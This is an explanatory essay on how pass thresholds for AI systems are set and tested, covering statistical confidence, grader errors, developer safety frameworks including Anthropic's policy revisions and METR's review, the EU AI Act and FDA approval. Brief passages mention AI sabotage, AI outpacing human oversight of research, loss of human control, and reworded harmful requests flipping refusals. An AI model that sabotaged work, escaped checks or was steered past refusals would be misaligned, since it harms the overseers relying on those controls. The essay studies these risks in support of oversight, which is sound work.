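The evidence is weaker than that suggests. A rate of 2.8% would be 5.6 cases out of 200, so the figure must be some kind of average. If each case counted once, 5 inconsistent cases would give an exact upper bound of 5.2% and 6 would give 5.8%, so the system would narrowly fail either way. With a common approximation, the bound is about 4.7% and the system would pass. Lee and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling the results, which can also give a bound that is too low when there are few failures. An authority that sets a limit should therefore also specify the statistical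 method.

A threshold should also specify what it limits. Lee and colleagues describe the 5% both as a limit on the inconsistency rate and as a limit on the difference between the two rates. If it limits the difference, a system could be inconsistent with its human colleague almost 8% of the time and still pass.

Even a much larger test would only have shown that the AI agrees with human reviewers. If those reviewers tend to favour well-known suppliers, an AI with the same bias will agree with them closely. The designers did avoid one source of misleading agreement by not training the system on past tenders, from which it might have learned to copy earlier decisions.

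### Single tries and consistency

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a threshold also has to specify how many times a model must be right. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly. One always fails on the same 3% of questions, while the other has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question. If testers ask every question four times, the first model will get all four answers right on 97% of the questions and the second on about 88.5%.

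*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an accuracy score doesn't show whether a system's failures are predictable. Predictable failures are usually easier to manage, because an organisation can give people the tasks it expects the system to fail. A formatting mistake also counts the same as a deleted file in the score.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four closely related versions. The best five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. All five would meet a 95% threshold on the first measure, but none would on the second, where the highest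 score was 92.4%.

These figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built the families around questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. A company that uses a model only for text might see far fewer errors.

The strictest rule isn't right for every use. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions 100 times each and compared three rules for passing a question.

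| A question counts as passed if the model is right | Share passed | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times out of 100 | About 30% | No error is tolerable |
| At least 90 times | About 36% | Human levels of error are tolerable |
| At least 51 times | About 47% | The user asks several times and takes the majority answer |

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models do far better, but their scores also depend on the pass rule. Under another rule common in AI research, a model passes if it is right at least once in 100 tries. That rule makes sense when someone can recognise a good answer, as a novelist can when choosing among plots, but it would be absurd for drug doses.

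Meincke and colleagues also report that GPT-4o did not significantly outperform random guessing under the strictest rule. This is misleading because they compared its score with the 25% that a guesser would get on a single try at four-option questions. The strictest rule requires 100 correct answers in a row, and a guesser would have almost no chance of doing that on any question.

The difference between the rules probably matters most for middling systems, since very good models are nearly always right and very bad ones nearly always wrong. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the average success rate on programming tasks overstated the share of tasks that models could do without retries by up to 17.8 percentage points. The gap was widest for models in the middle of the range.

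### What can invalidate a pass

#### Rewording

Small changes in wording can change a model's answer. When Meincke and colleagues replaced "Please answer" with "I order you to answer", GPT-4o's success rate on some individual questions changed by about 60 percentage points. The rate rose on some questions and fell on others, so the average hardly changed. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

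*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that near-perfect scores may not hold when prompts vary slightly, and proposes measuring performance across "cousin prompts", which express similar requests in slightly different ways. Testers should include these variants but not count them as independent trials. If a model either understands a question in every wording or misunderstands it in every wording, then 30 questions in 10 wordings each provide only as much evidence as 30 trials. After a perfect score, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

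#### Unreliable graders

A bigger sample doesn't correct a grader's mistakes. Suppose the limit is 1%, a model's true error rate is 1.3% and an automated grader misses 30% of the errors. The measured rate will be about 0.9%, and after 100,000 answers the upper confidence bound will be about 0.96%, so the model will pass even though its true error rate is above the limit. Ghosh and colleagues designed the graders for the AILuminate benchmark to minimise this kind of mistake, in which an unsafe answer counts as safe.

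Testers can check graders against each other, but the percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure because graders can agree by chance. Two graders who each picked 3% of answers at random to mark as wrong would give the same verdict on about 94% of answers. Statisticians use measures that correct for this, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no such measure, though the papers were not a random sample. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about deployment.

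These minimums are hard even for people to meet. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks such as planning trips and comparing products. An agent passed a task if it scored at least 85% overall and at least 3 out of 5 on every part. In scoring the parts, the automated grader's agreement with human graders was 0.63, and the humans' agreement with each other was 0.64. In judging whether web pages supported the agents' claims, the figures were 0.71 and 0.81. The study used a slightly different statistic from the one Caban recommends, but on a strict reading of the 0.80 minimum, the automated grader would not be good enough for a deployment decision, and neither would the human graders when scoring the parts.

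Differences in examiners' strictness also affect whether human candidates pass. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British clinical examination for doctors, in which these differences changed about one pass/fail result in 25.

The answer key can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered every question correctly would score only about 84%, so it would fail a 90% threshold. Other tests are too easy to pass. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

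#### Use outside the tested conditions

Suppose a medical chatbot gets 0.5% of simple questions wrong and 10% of questions about drug interactions. If 5% of the test questions are about interactions and the rest are simple, its error rate on the test is just under 1%. If 20% of patients' questions are about interactions, its error rate in use is 2.4%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends an idea from software engineering, the operational profile, which specifies how often users make each type of demand. Testers can then weight their results by those frequencies.

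Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) show in *Beyond pass@1* that the gap between succeeding on a single attempt and succeeding consistently widens as tasks get longer. If an agent completed each step correctly 99% of the time and the errors were independent, it would finish a 50-step task without an error only 61% of the time.

Testers often use AI models to play customers, which is another way tests differ from real use. In research that Caban cites, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a pass could be least reliable for people who already get worse service.

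A pass can also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same outputs 30 days later, the average score had fallen from 69.0% to 61.4% because prices and other details on the web had changed. The system itself may change too, since many organisations use models that outside companies can update without telling them. Levy and Perl would require a new test after any material change to the system or its use. They also want a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and makes the car perform a safe manoeuvre.

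#### Training to the test

A model that has seen the questions in advance may pass without being able to answer new ones. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of their questions for general use, which makes it harder to pass this way.

Even if the questions are secret, a developer can pass by chance if it takes the test enough times. A system exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If its developer could take the test 14 times, with new questions each time, it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. Levy and Perl present quick retraining and retesting as an advantage of their method. Retraining may well improve the system, but the authority should count the attempts. If it allowed five, it could demand 99% confidence in each. For a 1% failure limit, that would mean 459 trials without a failure instead of 299.

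### The burden of proof

Many test results don't establish whether a system meets the limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate and a system is tested on 500 trials. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit, the system passes with at most 1 failure. If a regulator has to show with 95% confidence that the system exceeds the limit, the system passes with up to 9. Whether a system with 2 to 9 failures passes therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. A rule that only compared the measured rate with the limit would pass systems with up to 5 failures.

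The burden of proof also affects how much testing developers do. If the developer has to prove that the system is safe, a longer test helps a good system pass, but if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, a short test protects the developer best. With only 20 trials, a system could fail once, a measured rate of 5%, and still not be rejected under a 1% limit.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that safety cases usually end in a yes-or-no claim, which leaves decision-makers unsure how confident to be in it. It recommends stating that confidence as a probability, partly so that developers can see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough, as Rudner argued about scientific hypotheses.

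Levy and Perl place the burden of proof on the developer. That is reasonable for a braking system, because pedestrians did not choose the risk and the developer can pay for more tests. It is less clearly reasonable for a melanoma program in a region with no dermatologists, where patients may die while the developer collects more evidence. An authority can reduce that risk by allowing limited use with extra checks in the meantime, as NICE did with DERM.

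When a limit is extremely strict, who has the burden of proof matters more than the limit itself. For example, no practical test can show that a braking system fails less than once in a billion trials. If developers must prove this by testing alone, the limit amounts to a ban. If regulators must instead prove that a system exceeds the limit, a system that fails once in a million trials will usually pass any practical test, even though its failure rate is a thousand times the limit.

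## Thresholds set by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models mostly choose the limits, run the tests and judge the results themselves. They set out how they will do this in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, Centre for the Governance of AI).

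### How a safety framework works

Under a framework, the developer first names a danger, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer then defines a capability threshold for that danger, lists the safeguards a model must have if it crosses the threshold, and tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer is supposed to hold it back.

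The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds for ordinary safeguards to be appropriate. If a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could release it with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, but also had to test it again to confirm that it didn't need even stronger ones. The ASL-3 safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who has access and security against theft of the model.

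Any such framework also needs an acceptance threshold for the safeguards, which is easier to overlook. If 1,000 people ask a model for help with a weapon and its filter stops 99% of them, ten get through. Somebody has to decide whether that remaining risk is acceptable, and they can't do so from a definition of the model's capabilities alone.

### One danger in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover the danger of AI that automates AI research. If models did most of the work of improving their successors, progress might become too fast for people to check. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

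| Developer | Capability thresholds for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to AI |
| OpenAI | Lower: the equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Higher: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
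| Google DeepMind | Lower: AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past because of AI. Higher: a model that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

A company whose research AI had made twice as fast could meet Anthropic's definition but would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Whether it met Google DeepMind's lower threshold would depend on what "substantially" means. The consequences of meeting a threshold also differ. OpenAI's framework required strong security at the lower level and, at the higher level, a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommended tighter security at each level. Anthropic commits itself to pursuing a list of safety goals.

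At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Of all these people, the Trust's trustees are the closest to outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its planned share sale, they have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors.

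### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

None of these definitions specifies how much harm the company is prepared to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that developers had no clear limits on the probability and severity of harm, though they accept some risk with every release. They proposed that developers set such limits first and use them to determine the capability thresholds.

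The first step is to choose which harms the limit covers. The second is to choose the acceptable level of risk, which means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty. Analysts then build a risk model, which sets out the steps by which an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. They use it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back within it.

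Suppose the limit is that AI may add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic. If 100 people a year seriously try to cause one, a model reaches the limit when it raises each person's chance of success by one in a million, so the capability threshold should be set at that increase. A model that raised each person's chance by nine in a million would add nine times the permitted risk. A filter that stopped nine in ten of those people from getting help would bring the added risk just under the limit.

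However, nobody knows how many people would try. If 1,000 people tried instead of 100, the same model with the same filter would be nine times over the limit. While risk estimates are this poor, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which they can test more directly. Risk thresholds should inform those decisions without determining them, and could play a larger part if the estimates improve.

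An explicit limit on risk helps even when the estimates are rough. A company that writes down its limit beforehand will find it harder to persuade itself that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently across dangers, and replace a safeguard with a better one without rewriting the goal. But a strict limit gives developers a reason to underestimate risk. A developer eager to release the model in the example could assume that only 10 people would try.

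Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds, but consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define them, because doing so means deciding how much risk a society will accept. Levy and Perl propose a similar division of labour between a public authority and the developer.

### The case for letting developers decide

A developer sees a dangerous ability first, often months before the public can use the model. Outsiders can misjudge even the general trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Including the company's recent internal models raised an estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator whose review began at release would also miss dangers that arise earlier,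 when staff use a new model to write code or run experiments.

Developers can also act sooner than lawmakers. Anthropic had a framework in 2023, and Williams and Freund report that frameworks like it later became a basis for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers might have taken longer or written worse rules without a working example.

Being able to revise rules is valuable because early ones are likely to be wrong. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund report his view that the ASL-3 protections took great effort and that the highest level on the commonly used security scale, meant to resist the most capable states, can't currently be reached. If a law had required that level in 2023, companies would now have to break it or stop work.

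Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they test its safeguards and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. On this view, a threshold written by people who don't understand developers' choices could miss most of what makes a model safe.

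These are strong reasons for developers to run tests, estimate risks and design safeguards, but weaker reasons for letting them choose how much risk other people should bear. An engineer can know exactly how a filter works without knowing whether ten failures in a thousand are too many.

### Conflicts of interest and people without a say

A developer benefits when its model passes. Anthropic planned to raise roughly $60 billion in its share sale, based on the number of new shares and the expected price. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the original filing, describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic therefore expects its business to depend on the same research that its framework treats as a danger.

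Most of the people at risk are not customers. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law balance its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust also gives people with no financial stake in the company a role in choosing directors. Few companies have comparable arrangements. But directors who consider the public's interests are still deciding for the public, and Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

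The company can also change the rule. Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that it warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company can use this power to correct a bad threshold or to relax an inconvenient one, so its record of revisions matters.

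### How Anthropic's capability thresholds changed

Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. A ninth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Five of the nine date from 2026, including the largest revision, version 3.0, in February. The table tracks the capability thresholds for AI research.

| Version | Next capability threshold | Main commitment on reaching it |
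|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A model able to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely | Make an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue the relevant goals in a published safety roadmap |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A model that could replace all research staff, or an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress | Pursue company plans for security, monitoring and testing |

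Version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's policy. It removed the threshold based on an entry-level researcher and kept only the more advanced of the two existing capability thresholds, so a model could improve further before the policy required anything new. It also weakened the requirement that applied at that point. Instead of requiring an affirmative case, the policy now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument", though Anthropic's risk reports may include some of the same analysis.

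The later change is harder to classify. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic now compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has observed without such help. If progress averaged 1 unit a year between 2018 and 2024 but reached 1.3 in its best long stretch, doubling the average would take 2 units a year, while doubling the best stretch would take 2.6, so the new comparison can be harder to meet. But Anthropic now only has to expect the doubling, not observe it. The definition is more detailed, but it also requires Anthropic to judge whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up and whether the trend is likely to accelerate further.

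Other parts of version 3.0 were looser or vaguer. Anthropic removed language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead, which it now considers too rigid, and moved protection against theft by governments into its recommendations for the industry. It dropped radiological and nuclear risks without giving a reason. Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added sabotage by AI models as a danger, and promised to publish regular risk reports that also cover some unreleased models and to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was similar. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

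Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was competition. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to announce that it had crossed a capability threshold, because the announcement would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but later accepted it, partly because they would rather a company be candid about what it will do than make a promise it is unlikely to keep. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. An escape clause originally applied only in an extreme emergency, but version 2.0 extended it to any case where a rival was about to cross the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

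I find Anthropic's second reason less persuasive than its first. If a company avoids announcing bad news because the consequences are severe, one remedy is to make them less severe, and another is to let somebody else decide when the company has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund suggest further commitments that Anthropic could have managed by itself, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

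### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share-sale documents that it had met its capability threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. Two weeks earlier, it had stated in the original filing that no current model exceeded the threshold, and on 2 November it had warned in another amendment that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

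METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had been examining the same question with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the staff involved thought Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

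That range includes the capability threshold itself, so the burden of proof matters here too. The estimate would be insufficient whether Anthropic had to show that its progress had not doubled or a critic had to show that it had.

#### The August risk report

METR also criticised how Anthropic had described its progress in August. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

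METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording placed Anthropic below the threshold of two, but the private analysis could not support that with confidence, because the 1.5% difference between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

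METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the capability threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The dispute was therefore about whether the models had crossed a threshold that served as an early warning, and how openly the company had described this.

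In May, METR (2026) had already criticized the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how staff used its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

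#### How late the alarm sounds

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, and Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

AI improves through better methods and through more computing power. Suppose better methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, in the simple form

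$$\text{research output} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiments}}$$

then with no extra experiments, labour has to grow by the square of the increase in output, or 4 to 9 times. Since easy discoveries run out faster when research speeds up, Cotra's final guess is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The model is crude, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. If the result is roughly right, a company can almost completely change how it does research before it meets Anthropic's definition. In February, Anthropic removed a capability threshold that a model would have met if it could do an entry-level researcher's job. That threshold might have given an earlier warning.

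This is also a good argument for counting expected progress. Benchmark results appear only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards.

#### What outsiders could check

METR saw more of a developer's internal evidence than evaluators usually do. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic also let METR interview employees. Readers of METR's public report can compare the trend in an internal index of model capabilities with METR's conclusion.

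METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers can't examine it, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe which important subjects were missing. The gaps include forecasts, the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the danger the policy addresses, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors.

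The terms of access also depend on the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's assessment can't confirm the reasoning behind the November announcement either, because METR measured an acceleration that had already happened, while Anthropic relied on what it expected. On 9 November, a day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the capability threshold. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

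Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its plans at this point include recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. They also include ambitious security research and tougher testing of safeguards. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. An announcement that has few consequences for the company is easier to make honestly, as Anthropic had argued in February, but it also restrains the company less. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, so outsiders have no published forecast to compare with what happens.

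## Thresholds set by legislators and regulators

A government can impose a threshold on companies that never agreed to it, and voters can remove the politicians responsible. But few AI laws set a pass mark. The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to be accurate enough but lets the companies that supply them choose the number. In the United States, the FDA judges diagnostic software one product at a time. A California statute includes a numerical threshold for deaths, but only to define which risks companies must plan for.

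### "Appropriate" accuracy in the EU AI Act

The Act's accuracy duty covers only high-risk systems. Some of these have sensitive uses that the Act lists, including education, policing and public services. Others are products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. A melanoma program would probably belong to the second group.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" here means how well a system performs its intended task, not the share of answers that are right, so each company has to choose its own metrics. Under the law, the European Commission should encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement (European Commission, *Article 15*). An explanatory note to the law ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (European Commission, *Recital 74*), so a level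 that is appropriate today may be too low once other systems improve.

The Act does require the company to set a threshold. Under Article 9, the company must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It must also document which metrics it used, why they were suitable and how accurate the system is for relevant groups of people. But two companies selling rival melanoma programs could require different sensitivities, such as 95% and 85%, and each program could pass its own company's test.

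For most high-risk systems, nobody outside the company checks the number before the system goes on sale. The melanoma program would probably be an exception, because medical software of this kind usually needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. After a system goes on sale, national authorities monitor it and can fine companies that break the rules.

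An authority that thought 85% was too low would have little basis for challenging it. In *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, whether accuracy records exist is a yes-or-no question, but whether the thresholds suit the intended use requires judgement in context. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to companies.

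Engineers who want software to check compliance automatically must choose a numerical threshold. In *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), the company derives its threshold from the system's documented past performance and a minimum based on the state of the art, then records the reasons with the test result. This gives an auditor something specific to dispute, although a company with a poor record would start from a low baseline.

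Paul and Nandy also show how a system can get worse without triggering a new assessment. In their example, a chatbot that advises on credit gets 4% of questions wrong when the company assesses it. Three weeks later, the company updates the documents the chatbot consults, and the error rate rises to 9%. The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the underlying model hasn't changed.

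### Acceptable residual risk

The Act has a separate rule for residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The sentence doesn't specify who decides this, but in practice the company makes that judgment first because it has to run the risk management system.

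Companies must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which could be very demanding. Suppose a developer could find one more melanoma in every 100,000 patients by spending £5 million on training photographs. This is technically feasible, so a literal reading might require it. Under the British nuclear regulator's ALARP principle, the developer could refuse if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

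Legal scholars have tried to combine the two approaches. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was a draft, calls the Commission's original test of acceptability unworkable. It supports amendments that would add reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations, involve stakeholders more and have regulators give guidance. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act through ALARP, along with precaution and proportionality. That reading is more practical, but it makes the threshold depend on the monetary value placed on a life, and the Act gives no figure for that either.

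### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the current dates.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as education and policing | From 2 December 2027 |
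| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on sale when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole product line, so a company that sells one unit of a device before the deadline can go on selling identical units. In 2035, a private clinic could still be buying a melanoma program from 2028 that had never met the Act's accuracy duty, although medical device law would still apply to it. The company also has a reason not to improve the program, since a significant design change would end the exemption.

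### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Article 15 doesn't apply to a general-purpose model as such. Developers of the most advanced models must instead assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. A company that signs it defines tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what the model can do, explains which tiers it would accept and allows a safety margin. It agrees to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

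The Code therefore requires a company to write its own acceptance criteria and defend them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that companies also decide what counts as an adequate justification. One of its examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task.

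How testers count refusals can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, succeeds at 30 and refuses the other 40. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 50% if testers leave them out and 70% if they count as successes. If the threshold is 60%, only the last and most cautious method would require stronger safeguards. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, without prescribing the method. Developers would then have to explain each judgement, and outsiders could compare them.

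The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can rely on the Code to show how they meet their obligations, but signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply. The Office could therefore reject a company's view that a risk is acceptable, but it would have to justify that decision without an official figure for how much risk is too much.

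### Case-by-case approval at the FDA

The FDA judges whether a diagnostic AI product's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, rather than applying a single pass mark to all such products. It usually bases this judgment on a study whose targets the manufacturer fixed in advance, since a company that chose them after seeing the results could always pass.

The best-known example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and tells a family doctor whether to refer the patient. No eye specialist needs to interpret the photographs. The developers' trial recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, with targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

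IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The published report gives 87.2% and 90.7% after adjusting for how the researchers recruited patients. Both sets of figures beat the targets. However, the system's true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 82%. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity exceeded 85%, it would have had to find about 177 of the 198. Whether it passed therefore depends on whether the target applied to the measured sensitivity or to the lower end of its confidence interval.

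A sensitivity target of 85% can be reasonable even for a disease that can blind people, because about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. If 1,000 people with the disease visited a family doctor and only half also saw a specialist, 500 cases would go undetected even if the specialists never made a mistake. A program that tested all 1,000 with 85% sensitivity would miss 150.

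Once the FDA has authorised a new type of device, later manufacturers can usually get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They don't have to argue every question afresh, but the standard could slip if each device were slightly worse than the one before. The FDA can prevent this by writing a minimum standard into the rules for a type of device, as it did in its 2026 order on skin cancer devices.

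The FDA has also adapted its process to software that changes often. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future updates and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. Setting requirements for later versions in advance would have helped with the credit chatbot whose error rate rose to 9%.

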